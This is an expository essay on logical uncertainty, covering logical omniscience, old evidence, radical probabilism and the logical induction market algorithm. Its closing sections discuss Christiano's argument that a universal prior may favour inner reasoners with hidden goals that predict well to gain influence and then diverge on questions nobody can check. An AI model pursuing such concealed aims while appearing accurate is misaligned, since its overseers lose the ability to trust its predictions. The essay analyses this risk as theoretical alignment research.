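Standard probability theory gives a person no way to compare two possible results of her own deliberation. It assigns zero probability to anything impossible, even if nobody has yet discovered that it is impossible, so it cannot represent uncertainty about the result of a fixed calculation.

### Logical omniscience

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a box with one chute going in and two coming out. A complicated machine inside sends each ball to one of the exits. A person who doesn't know which machine is in the box can give each exit a probability. But once she knows the design, probability theory assumes she also knows where the ball will come out, however long that would take to work out. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience.

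It follows directly from the probability axioms, which give every logical truth a probability of 1. If T is a theorem and X is any other statement, then

P(X | T) = P(X and T) / P(T) = P(X).

Conditioning on T changes nothing, so an agent who obeys the axioms has nothing to learn from a proof.

The usual reason for obeying the probability axioms is to keep one's probabilities coherent, meaning that they don't commit one to a set of bets that would lose in every possible state of the world. A theorem is true in every possible state, so anyone who bets against one is bound to lose. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), finds this result absurd. He argues that not knowing the smallest prime above a million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

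The statistician I. J. Good accepted that a person's probabilities can change as she thinks, even if she observes nothing new, and he called such probabilities "evolving". In chess, for example, the rules already determine who wins from a given position under perfect play, but a player's confidence changes as she examines more moves. Good thought a theory of probability should allow for this.

Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (first published in 1967), considers someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The theory of personal probability requires her to compute the digit, even if the prize is £10 and the computer time costs £50. In that case, it seems sensible to give each digit a probability of 1/10 and save the money. Hacking allows this by redefining possibility, so that a state is possible for a person if she doesn't know that it is ruled out. She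 is then incoherent only if she bets against something she already knows.

### Old evidence

Logical omniscience also causes trouble for ordinary scientific evidence. On the standard definition, which Eells gives in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, evidence confirms a theory for a person if the theory is more probable for her given the evidence than without it. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that a fact she already knows can never meet this condition. If she is certain of the evidence e, then P(e) = 1 and P(e | T) = 1 for any theory T she takes seriously, and Bayes' rule gives

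P(T | e) = P(T) × 1/1 = P(T).

Yet Einstein used the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit to argue for general relativity, Newton relied on Kepler's laws, and Copernicus relied on observations going back millennia. By this formula, none of that evidence supported their theories.

Garber sees two problems. The first is why the anomaly still counts as evidence for people who accepted relativity long ago. He suggests that it would have raised their confidence if they hadn't known about it. The second is how the anomaly raised Einstein's confidence when he did know about it. The first answer doesn't work for Einstein, because what would have happened can't explain a change that actually happened. Garber answers that Einstein learned that his theory implied the anomaly.

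If a scientist designs a theory to fit a known fact, the fit shouldn't make her more confident in the theory, because she has already taken it into account. A logically omniscient scientist is always in this position, since she sees all the consequences of a theory as soon as she thinks of it. This is why Hutter could say old evidence is no problem for the ideal universal prior.

When an ordinary scientist discovers that a hypothesis h entails e, she could set P(e | h) to 1 and adjust her other beliefs until they are coherent again, in the spirit of Good's evolving probabilities. Garber objects that this could raise the probability of h, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how she adjusts her other beliefs. The method also fails in Einstein's case, because he was already certain of e, so P(e | h) was already 1 and there was nothing to adjust.

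Garber prefers to treat "h entails e" as a sentence in its own right and condition on it in the usual way. The possible worlds are then all the combinations of true and false for the sentences in use. The only extra rule is that e must hold whenever h and "h entails e" both hold. He proves that a coherent person can then be unsure whether h entails e, even if she is certain of e. In his numerical example, e is certain and the other probabilities are

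| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---:|---:|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

She starts with a probability of 0.4 for h. When she proves that h entails e, only the first column is left, and the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The increase depends entirely on the numbers in the table. If the top row were 0.1 and 0.3 and both entries below were 0.3, h would still start at 0.4, but the same discovery would reduce it to 0.25. So Garber showed only that old evidence can support a new theory, and he admitted that someone would have to check whether the scientists in the historical cases had suitable beliefs. Glymour agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but he thought the interesting question was what kind of connection counts, and the change in probability was the least interesting part.

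Garber makes room for logical learning by giving up on a general learner, which is a bigger difficulty for a general-purpose prior. He compares a Bayesian robot scientist, which has a single language for every subject, with a Bayesian hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences she needs for her current problem. The possible worlds in the robot's language are the logically possible ones, so logical omniscience returns. The universal prior is supposed to work like the robot, with nobody to pick the relevant sentences and give them sensible starting probabilities.

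### Striking out a case

A simple logical update involves two sentences, A and B. There are four cases: both are true, only A is true, only B is true, or neither is. Suppose each has a probability of 1/4. A proof that A implies B rules out the case in which only A is true, and the other three now have a probability of 1/3 each. A is true in one of them and B in two, so the proof lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises that of B from 1/2 to 2/3, without settling whether either is true.

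Whether this update is an improvement depends on the starting probabilities. Let A be "this number is divisible by four" and B be "this number is even", where the number is the result of an enormous calculation that nobody has done. Half of all whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four. The probability of B was a sensible 1/2 before the proof, and the update moved it to 2/3. The mistake was to treat the four cases as equally likely, which nobody would do after thinking about what the sentences mean.

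The order in which proofs arrive matters too. Suppose the reasoner assigns another sentence, C, a probability of 1/2, independent of everything else, and then finds a proof that C implies A. The proof rules out the case in which C is true and A is false, which doubles the odds on A. Ten such proofs, for ten different sentences, multiply the odds by 1,024, although nobody has proved any of the ten sentences. Each proof that A implies another sentence of this kind halves the odds. Her confidence in A therefore depends on which proofs she happens to find first, and someone who chose the proofs for her could push it a long way in either direction. She could try to allow for how the proofs were chosen, but she would need another prior for that.

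The method also quickly becomes unmanageable. Each new sentence doubles the number of cases, so 300 sentences give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ruling out every impossible case requires finding every contradiction, and once the sentences can express general claims about arithmetic, no algorithm can always decide whether a case contains one.

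### Probabilities over sentences

The logician Haim Gaifman extended this approach to infinitely many sentences, replacing the four cases with complete consistent theories. Each theory contains either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ in a formal language, without contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein explain that a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences corresponds to a probability distribution over these theories. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it. A reasoner with limited time can start with any assignments of true and false that look consistent so far and drop each one when she finds a contradiction in it.

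The axioms of arithmetic leave some sentences undecided, so many complete theories extend the axioms, and a prior has to assign weights to these theories. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a procedure that draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely to come up. It accepts each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and everything accepted so far, rejects the rest, and continues forever. The prior probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the resulting theory. Theorems always end up in it, because a theorem can't conflict with a consistent theory that includes the axioms.

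Suppose an undecided sentence takes 10 bits to write down and its negation takes 11, and no other accepted sentence settles the matter first. The sentence is twice as likely as its negation to come up first, so its probability is 2/3. As in the universal prior, a hypothesis gets more weight merely for being shorter.

Nobody can run this procedure exactly, because it requires checking consistency. But if a program keeps searching for contradictions, its estimates will approach the right probabilities, although nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther defined another prior over sentences, in which observed instances can confirm a general law. According to Soares and Fallenstein, Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can even approximate this prior. Soares and Fallenstein don't consider Demski's prior fully satisfactory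 either, and say it isn't clear which properties a prior over sentences ought to have.

No program can compute coherent probabilities exactly if it has to give every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1. If a program did compute such an assignment, P, we could use it to build a complete theory.

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic and go through them in order, accepting either each sentence or its negation. Let C be the conjunction of everything accepted so far, and keep P(C) above zero.
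2. For the next sentence φ, P(C and φ) + P(C and not φ) = P(C), so at least one of the two terms is positive. Compute both to more and more decimal places until one is clearly above zero, and accept φ or "not φ" accordingly.
3. The resulting theory is complete. It is consistent, because a contradiction has probability zero, and it includes every theorem, because the negation of a theorem has probability zero. A program can also decide whether any given sentence belongs to it.
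4. Now write a program D that checks whether the theory contains the sentence "D prints 0". If it does, D prints 1, and if it doesn't, D prints 0. (Programmers have a standard method for letting a program refer to its own code.)

D always stops, and arithmetic can prove the output of any program that stops. If the theory contains "D prints 0", then D prints 1, so the theory also contains "D does not print 0" and is inconsistent. If the theory doesn't contain "D prints 0", then D prints 0, and the theory is missing a theorem. Both cases contradict step 3, so P cannot exist.

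Putnam used a similar argument against computable predictors. A reasoner who can compute all her probabilities must therefore either break the probability axioms or assign some theorem a probability below 1.

### Two ways a prior can lack logical information

The ideal universal prior avoids this problem for its own programs. It already reflects what every program prints, including those that would run longer than the age of the universe, so computing a program's output can't change it.

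A computable substitute lacks this information. Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One is 103 bits long and has already printed a 0 as its next bit. The other is 100 bits long, so it has eight times the weight, but it is still calculating. A substitute that splits its weight equally between the two possible bits gives 0 a probability of 5/9. If the unfinished program then prints a 1, the probability of 0 drops to 1/9, even though no new data have arrived.

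The other failure concerns the choice of prior, and more computing power does not fix it. Suppose someone proves that a certain 100-bit program simulates a universe whose inhabitants take over the program's output channel. The ideal prior already accounts for whatever they print, and the program's weight stays at 2^−100 after the proof. But the person using the prior might decide that this hypothesis deserves much less credence than its length suggests. She might also learn that this simulated universe takes 700 fewer bits to describe on her universal machine than on another she could just as easily have picked. The programs in the mixture are hypotheses about the data, not about which machine or weighting she should have chosen, so Bayes' rule gives her no way to use what she has learned.

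This second failure matters more to Christiano's argument because it would affect even people with unlimited computing power, and because some hypotheses in the prior may contain reasoners who have done the thinking that the people who wrote the prior skipped.

### Changing a prior by thinking

In *Radical Probabilism* and the discussion that followed it, Demski argues that people can improve a prior just by thinking about it, and that this isn't a Bayesian update. Suppose the owner of the coins got her figure of one in 1,024 from a long calculation. She checks it, finds a mistake, and corrects the figure to one in two. Her hypotheses were about which coin she had drawn, so she had none about mistakes in her arithmetic to condition on. She could have included hypotheses about such mistakes, but she might then have got their probabilities wrong.

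The name "radical probabilism" comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. On the traditional Bayesian view, a rational person changes her beliefs only when she observes something. She becomes certain of what she observed, and her probabilities conditional on that observation stay the same. Jeffrey dropped all three requirements. Suppose she glimpses a cloth in dim light and becomes 80 per cent confident that it is red. If she thinks the cloth is 90 per cent likely to be hers if it is red and 20 per cent likely if it isn't, she can set her new probability that it is hers to the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. This rule, called Jeffrey conditioning, doesn't require certainty but still keeps the conditional probabilities fixed.

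Jeffrey also allowed the conditional probabilities to change. Demski's example is a convincing proof that P = NP, which would mean every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists expect the opposite, and someone who saw such a proof might not know what to think until she had considered it carefully. Something similar happens whenever someone reaches a better conclusion by thinking longer. Demski doesn't think this amounts to conditioning on the output of a computation, and says he would have little interest in Jeffrey's view if it weren't for logical uncertainty.

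According to a well-known argument, anyone who departs from Bayes' rule can be exploited. A bookmaker who knows how a person will change her mind can offer her bets now and later that together guarantee her a loss. But *Radical Probabilism* points out that the bookmaker needs to know this in advance. If he knows and she doesn't, he wins because he is better informed, not because she is irrational. The argument therefore applies only to changes of mind that she can predict. Even a computer that follows a formula and has its own code may be unable to predict its changes, because running the calculation may be the only way to find out what it will conclude.

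A Bayesian could add an event such as "I thought about it and ended up with these probabilities" and condition on that. Demski accepts that this is possible, but objects that the Bayesian can't choose suitable probabilities for the event until she knows where her thinking will end. Bayes' rule then only describes the change after the fact. This seems a good answer, because a reasoner needs a method for reaching the new probabilities, and conditioning on this event doesn't provide one.

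Jeffrey's view still requires a person's beliefs to settle down eventually. If her probability for a claim keeps crossing the same value forever, a bookmaker can sell her a bet each time it is on one side and charge her a small fee to cancel it each time it is on the other. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that her beliefs will settle. Suppose Hutter's drawer also contains a fair coin, and the person who draws it considers only the two original types, which land heads a third and two thirds of the time. Each tail cancels a head, so the fair coin will keep bringing the two types level forever, and each time the next toss will move her probability for each type from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3.

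She could avoid this by including a fair coin among her hypotheses. The imaginary Jeffrey in *Radical Probabilism* replies that many of the obvious fixes would fail on a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. The post leaves open whether some general prior could always converge. It cites a theorem, with many caveats, that no computable prior can guarantee convergence for a sufficiently rich set of observable statements, but notes that this limit might not apply to the universal prior because it isn't computable.

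Anyone building a learner needs more than this, because beliefs that eventually settle can still be badly wrong when a decision is due. Jeffrey's theory allows revising a prior after further thought, but it doesn't specify how far or in which direction to move it. Logical induction is an attempt to supply an algorithm that does.

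## How far does logical induction supply the missing logical updates?

Good and Hacking both wanted to excuse a reasoner for losing bets on facts she hadn't had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this idea precise by limiting the bookmaker. It treats probabilities as prices of shares in sentences. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. The prices have to withstand only betting strategies that a computer can work out efficiently.

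### A market in sentences

Each day, a slow deductive process adds theorems to a list, and the market sets a new price for every sentence. In the standard example, the list for day n, D_n, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The prices for day n, P_n, can reflect theorems that are not yet on that list.

A trader is a program that turns the history of prices into an order to buy or sell shares. It must write its order for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It can also sell shares it doesn't own, and then it owes $1 for each one if the sentence is true. If T_i(φ) is the number of shares of φ that it buys on day i, counting sales as negative, its net worth after day n is

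Σ T_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)), summed over all sentences φ and all days i up to n,

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.

Since nobody knows all these truth values, the definition covers every assignment W that is still plausible on day n. A plausible assignment makes everything in D_n true and is consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, over all days and all plausible assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market that meets this criterion a logical inductor.

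Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never risks more than $5 and gains 50 cents a day without limit from then on, so this market fails the criterion.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, at least one of them is true in every plausible assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would price provability instead of truth. Valuing shares by plausible assignments lets unprovable sentences keep a positive price.

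### From a list of traders to a set of prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm that computes one.

1. List all the efficient traders. The algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and replaces the order with an empty one if the program overruns. Trader number k begins trading on day k.
2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, and shrink any order that could put it more than b dollars behind in a plausible assignment. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good strategy needs, so the algorithm runs a copy of each trader with every whole-number budget.
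3. Merge all the copies into one firm, multiplying the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^−(k+b).
4. Find prices at which the firm can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. Publish them, and start again the next day.

The last step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Any continuous rule that moves points around within a solid cube leaves at least one point where it is. The cube has one dimension for each sentence the firm trades that day. The rule takes a set of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the firm would order, and then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. If the firm would order 0.6 − p shares at a price of p, for example, the only price the rule leaves unchanged is 60 cents. In general, when no price changes, the firm orders nothing, except perhaps to buy shares at $1 or sell them at $0, and neither trade can make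 money.

The algorithm then searches for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, and so less than $1 in total. But if any trader on the list exploited the market, the firm would too, because it makes a fixed share of that trader's profits and its other members can lose only a limited amount. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

Brouwer's theorem applies only if traders respond smoothly to prices, so the definition requires each trader to change its orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, and there would be no price at which it stopped trading. Logicians have a standard method for writing such sentences in arithmetic. If there is one for each day, their prices converge on 50 cents, so closely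 that no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents the price will fall on.

### Betting on sevens

Let φ_n be the sentence that the nth in a sequence of digits of pi is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the digits' positions with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the position in φ_4 is already too large to write out. They assume that no efficient strategy, even one that watches the prices, can select from these digits so that sevens appear more or less often than one time in ten. Nobody has proved this, but it is hard to see how such a strategy could work.

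One possible trader buys one share of φ_n if the price is below 9 cents and sells one if it is above 11 cents. To keep its orders continuous, it shrinks them gradually to zero as the price rises from 9 to 9.5 cents or falls from 11 to 10.5 cents. It never has more than one share outstanding, so after a full bet it waits for the deductive process to settle that digit.

If the price is stuck at 8 cents, a thousand purchases cost the trader $80 and pay about $100. If it is stuck at 12 cents, a thousand sales bring in $120 and the trader pays out about $100, so it gains about $20 either way. It may fall behind for a while, since the number of sevens in a thousand random digits typically varies by nine or ten. But the proportion of sevens among its bets tends to one in ten, so it eventually stays ahead and its worst loss is finite. Its gains would have no limit if the price of φ_n on day n kept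 falling below 9 cents or rising above 11. The criterion rules out unlimited gains with a finite worst loss, so from some day onwards the price stays between 9 and 11 cents. Other traders with narrower limits force it towards 10 cents.

Inside the algorithm, this trader profits mainly from other traders. While it is buying at 8 cents, the price can stay there only if other traders in the firm sell about as many shares. The sellers lose money on average, and their budgets limit their losses. Once those budgets run out, nothing offsets the buying, and the algorithm has to raise the price until the trader stops.

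### A prior over traders

The multipliers 2^−(k+b) are themselves a written-down prior. Someone has to put the traders in order, and a trader's place on the list determines how much money it can make before prices must reflect what it has learned. After scaling, all the budgets together come to

Σ b × 2^−(k+b) = 2.

The other copies can therefore lose at most $2 between them, and the firm gains less than $1 overall. The scaled profit of any one copy is therefore less than $3, so trader k with budget b can make less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars over all time. If the pi trader is twentieth on the list and is never down by as much as a dollar, it can make up to about $6.3 million. At a profit of a cent a share, that allows more than 600 million bets against wrong prices.

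This handicap resembles the one that program length imposes in the universal prior. A trader that starts with $1 and repeatedly spends nearly all its money on true sentences priced at 50 cents nearly doubles its money each time. Trader k can double its money about k + 2 times before it reaches the limit. Each doubling corresponds to one bit of log loss for the market, so the trader's place on the list acts as a handicap, measured in bits, relative to its rivals.

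The weights in *Logical Induction* penalise complicated strategies much more heavily than the universal prior does. If the strategies are listed in order of program length, a typical 100-bit program comes around number 2^100. The universal prior would give it a weight of 2^−100, but here its weight is about 2^(−2^100), and it cannot trade for the first 2^100 days. The proof would still work with any computable positive weights that have a finite sum, so the weights have to be chosen. Every choice gives a logical inductor, but these inductors can differ greatly in how long they take to use a good strategy.

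### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of properties from the criterion, often by describing a trader who would get rich if the property failed. The simplest is that the price of every sentence φ converges:

P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ) exists.

Jeffrey's theory also required beliefs to settle, and the argument is much the same. If the price kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high each time. The trader must limit its holdings, because exploitation requires limited losses, and buying 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would risk ever larger ones.

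The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems have a price of 1 and refutable sentences a price of 0. If φ and ψ cannot both be true, then

P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

No computable assignment can do all this for arithmetic, so no single day's prices can either. A sentence that the axioms leave undecided ends up with a price strictly between 0 and 1. A trader can guarantee this by buying one share when the price reaches 50 cents, another when it reaches 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1, but if the price fell towards zero it would collect unlimited shares, each of which might be worth $1. If the shortest description of the sentence has κ bits, its final price is at least C × 2^−κ for some fixed positive C. These bounds still allow a wide range of prices.

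The most important theorem for logical updates concerns patterns. Suppose an efficient program writes out an endless series of theorems φ_1, φ_2 and so on. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1,

however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Suppose that running it on input n takes 2^n days. From some point on, the sentence that its output for n is 0, 1 or 2 has a price close to $1 by day n. If that point comes before day 100, the price on day 100 is right about 10^30 days before the calculation finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. The prices of the three separate outputs also come to add up to 1, and in general the prices come to respect any such relation that an efficient program can list,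 including an implication that nobody has yet proved.

A computable substitute for the universal prior could use such prices. The substitute in the earlier example gave 0 a probability of 5/9 because it split the unfinished program's weight, 8/9 of the total, evenly between 0 and 1. If the market prices "the unfinished program will print 1" at 90 cents, the probability of 0 falls to 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.1, or 1/5, so part of the logical update happens before the program finishes.

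The inductor also learns to make any revision it can predict ahead of time. Today's price of φ_n approaches today's expectation of its price on a later day, so in the long run an efficient bookmaker can't exploit predictable changes in its prices.

The calibration theorem applies to any series of decidable sentences that an efficient program can write out. If infinitely many φ_n have prices near 80 cents on day n, and the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent. The theorem needs the convergence condition because sentences could come in clusters, each ten times the size of the last, with every sentence in a cluster true if one very distant digit of pi is even. Fifty cents is a reasonable price for each sentence, but just after a cluster of a billion true ones, at least 90 per cent of all the sentences so far have been true. The market then looks badly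 calibrated although it has made no avoidable mistake. If an efficient program can compute the outcome of each prediction before the next one is due, a stronger result holds, and the average error tends to zero.

Finally, a logical inductor can predict data. Add new symbols b_1, b_2 and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and read them as bits. If M is the universal prior, then for every string of bits x,

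P_∞(x) ≥ C × M(x)

for some positive constant C. This is dominance again, now over the universal prior itself. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this as universal induction "given enough time to think". M does not dominate P_∞ in return. P_∞ gives a positive probability to all the axioms of arithmetic being true together, while the probability that M gives to a growing list of them must shrink to zero.

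### How long is the long run?

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. If someone changes a logical inductor's prices on a finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues' example sets every price to zero on day 23, but the theorem would also hold if someone ruined the prices on the first trillion days. The criterion therefore gives no guarantee to a person who has to act on a particular day's price.

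The limit on each trader's profits applies to the algorithm from the start, but it doesn't limit how many days a trader can take to make those profits. It also allows any single price to be wrong by nearly the full dollar. A person who has to make twenty irreversible decisions is therefore no safer than she was with the universal prior's 10,000 bits, and slow feedback is now an additional problem. The pi trader can't finish learning from its bet on φ_4 until the deductive process settles φ_4, which will take longer than the universe will last.

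Conditional probabilities can also be wrong early. On day 17, the market might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent. The usual formula would then give φ a probability of 1,200 per cent given ψ, so the definition caps the answer at 100 per cent. Conditioning works properly in the limit, and the result is a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give, for every theorem, a day after which its price is reliable. Suppose a computable f(φ, ε) gave a day after which the price of φ, if φ is a theorem, always stays above 1 − ε. We could then find out whether φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a whole number m and a day later than f(φ, 1/m) on which the price of φ is at or below 1 − 1/m. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its final price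 is below 1, so the second search succeeds. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no program can do.

This result rules out a single computable bound that covers all theorems, but it doesn't rule out useful bounds for a limited class of sentences or traders. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how running time trades off against speed of convergence. *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians from September 2026, still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved statements and states the criterion in its original polynomial-time form.

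The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds prices by trying candidates one after another and checking each against every combination of truth values. With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^20 sets of prices (101^10) and 1,024 combinations of truth values. Whole cents soon become too coarse, because by day 30 the firm's permitted gain is less than a billionth of a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty.

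Allowing only traders that run in n² steps would make the inductor faster, but it would miss more patterns. The choice of polynomial time is arbitrary. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, even traders that run in exponential time cannot exploit an ordinary inductor's prices on certain very widely spaced days. An ordinary inductor therefore already contains more powerful reasoning, but one has to wait far longer for it.

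### Which updates are still missing?

Some gaps would remain however long the inductor ran. If the axioms don't imply a general law, the price of the law stays below $1, however many instances the deductive process confirms. In the example of the slow program, the inductor comes to assign high probability to each separate output but never becomes certain of the rule behind them. No computable method can reach certainty about such laws and keep the inductor's other properties. The algorithm also has no way to prioritize questions, so a person with one urgent question cannot direct more computation to it.

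Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure how well logical induction handles old evidence. In their algorithm, a newly admitted trader gets no credit for bets it would have won before it arrived. An earlier trader could make up for this by testing new theories against old data and betting on the ones that fit, as a physicist did with Mercury's orbit. But that trader would then be making the update, without changing the newcomer's weight.

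The same applies to the choice of prior. If someone proves that trader 7 will make a terrible forecast next year, trader 7 keeps its multiplier. Another trader can find the proof and bet against the forecast, which may be enough if that trader has enough weight and the result comes out in time. In this respect logical induction improves on a fixed weighting of programs, because some hypotheses can reason about others and profit from their mistakes.

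The drawback is that this reasoning is hard to inspect. Benson-Tilsen points out in *Open problem* that many logical facts enter the prices "behind the scenes", through traders that have computed for longer. In a closely related kind of inductor, once a computation has returned 0, nobody can get a sensible answer about what the inductor would have believed if the computation had returned 1. The person using the prices therefore relies on the traders for her logical updates, and some traders may have aims other than profit.

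## What happens when hypotheses reason better than the prior that contains them?

A trader with its own aims is dangerous only if it also predicts well enough to keep its money. In 2020 Christiano argued that very broad priors tend to favour this combination of independent aims and good prediction. His 2016 argument depended on civilisations in simulated universes, but the later version assumes much less. A universal prior contains programs that act as priors themselves, and if one of these inner priors is sufficiently better than the outer one, most of the weight will end up on it.

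A program that contains an inner prior is an indirect hypothesis, even if it simulates no other universe. Christiano admits there is no sharp line between direct and indirect hypotheses, but he still finds the distinction useful because our actual beliefs are direct. We think the universe is a lawful and simple place, not a hypothesis that some agent formed while solving a prediction problem.

### Typing every letter ten times

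*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates the indirect route with an invented variant of the programming language Python. Outside quotation marks, the programmer has to type every letter and digit ten times in a row. The computer reduces each run of ten to a single copy, deletes any letter or digit that she didn't repeat, and runs the result as ordinary Python. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so she can type exec with each letter repeated ten times and then write her whole program normally inside quotation marks.

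The escape costs 40 characters for exec and four for the brackets and quotation marks. If a program has m letters and digits outside quotes and r other characters, the two versions take

- direct: 10m + r characters;
- through exec: m + r + 44 characters.

The escape is shorter whenever 9m is more than 44, so it saves space once there are five or more letters. The program that prints "Hello, world!" has five letters outside quotes, in the command print. It takes 67 characters directly and 66 through exec. At eight bits a character, saving one character gives the indirect version 256 times the weight. With 1,000 letters, the direct version takes 10,000 characters and the escape 1,044, a difference of 71,648 bits.

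Christiano imagines a similar language in which the programmer would have to write an interpreter to use a better one. If the interpreter took 5,000 letters, she would have to type 50,000 characters before she could start her program. The interpreter would still reduce her total typing, but only for programs of more than 5,555 letters.

By the standard of dominance, the ten-letter language is a good basis for a universal prior, because its shortest program for any task is never much more than 44 characters, or 352 bits, longer than the shortest in ordinary Python. But it meets this standard only because programs can escape to ordinary Python through exec, so its special features can't be relied on. If its designers had built in security checks that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest program for almost any task would use exec and avoid them.

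### What a reasoner can add

Christiano argues that "draw a random program" isn't a very good prior, even in a sensible language. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its particular world could improve on it just by thinking. As with the simulated civilisations, the indirect hypothesis gets more weight than the direct one if specifying the agent takes fewer bits than its reasoning saves.

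In the ten-letter language, the escape takes 352 bits and saves 72 bits per letter. For a reasoner, the saving comes from the anthropic and logical updates that a written-down prior leaves out.

Christiano's simplest example is "I think therefore I am". We consider only hypotheses that explain why we exist and on which it matters what we do, even though other programs would also produce our experiences. This anthropic update excludes the overwhelming majority of programs. The reasoner can also work out which kinds of description make sense, instead of accepting an arbitrarily chosen language. This is part of the logical update, since it requires thought but no new data. Christiano finds this second kind of advantage harder to discuss precisely.

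Suppose, for illustration, that the anthropic update saves 60 bits, the logical update saves another 40, and the reasoner takes 30 bits to specify. The reasoner then starts 70 bits ahead of the direct hypothesis. If the designers add only the anthropic update to the outer prior, the reasoner is still 10 bits ahead, which gives it about a thousand times the weight of the direct hypothesis. If they add only the logical update, it is 30 bits ahead. If they add both, the reasoner falls 30 bits behind, because it still takes 30 bits to specify.

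This may be why Christiano finds it absurd to infer that we are being dreamt. He asks why the dreamer would give the real world a higher probability than the right prior does. If the outer prior already includes everything the reasoner could work out, describing the reasoner adds bits and, on average, saves none. But one commenter wouldn't be surprised if our world were an exception and got more weight indirectly than directly even under the right prior, since a night sky without aliens suggests that specifying our location takes a great many bits.

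An indirect hypothesis can be reasonable. A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* imagines that a theory about what simulators like to simulate explains the precise value of a physical constant, and that no other theory does. It would then make sense to think about the world by thinking about the simulators.

Christiano doubts that the malign universal prior will matter much in realistic cases. In his exchange with the reviewer, he argues that a learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is making terrible use of its resources, because it could have used the same computing power to be smart. If the hostile hypotheses were deleted, the learner would lose its best predictors and fall further behind its competitors. The reviewer replies that a learner might reason about the hostile agents without running them, which needn't waste anything. Christiano still thinks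 it better to learn what such agents have learned than to predict the world by predicting them.

### Good predictions for other reasons

Christiano has two worries about a prior that contains a better predictor than itself. He applies them to neural networks as well as to the universal prior, because fitting a network also relies implicitly on a prior that nobody would endorse.

His first worry is that the simplest good predictor may not generalise to the questions we care about. Suppose people can check whether a plan will produce a lot of paperclips, but not whether it will leave humanity flourishing. For any effective plan to make paperclips, there might be an equally competitive plan that leads to flourishing. An AI that wants paperclips can find its plan, but an AI that wants to help us can't recognise the plan it needs, which puts it at a disadvantage even though it isn't stupid.

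The second worry is that a predictor may do well for reasons other than wanting to be accurate. Agents with many different goals would choose to predict well as long as it got them influence, and some of those goals may be easier to specify than honest prediction. If honest prediction takes 40 bits to specify and there are 1,000 other goals that take 30 bits each, the other goals together have about a million times the weight. Past data can't distinguish the honest predictor from the others, because they all predict equally well until they reach a question whose answer nobody can check.

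*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that this could extend to unimportant predictions. No distant civilisation has a reason to manipulate those, but some agents might enjoy predicting well, and they could beat programs that have no preferences. Xu isn't sure whether these agents would be dangerous, though they might want to make our universe more predictable.

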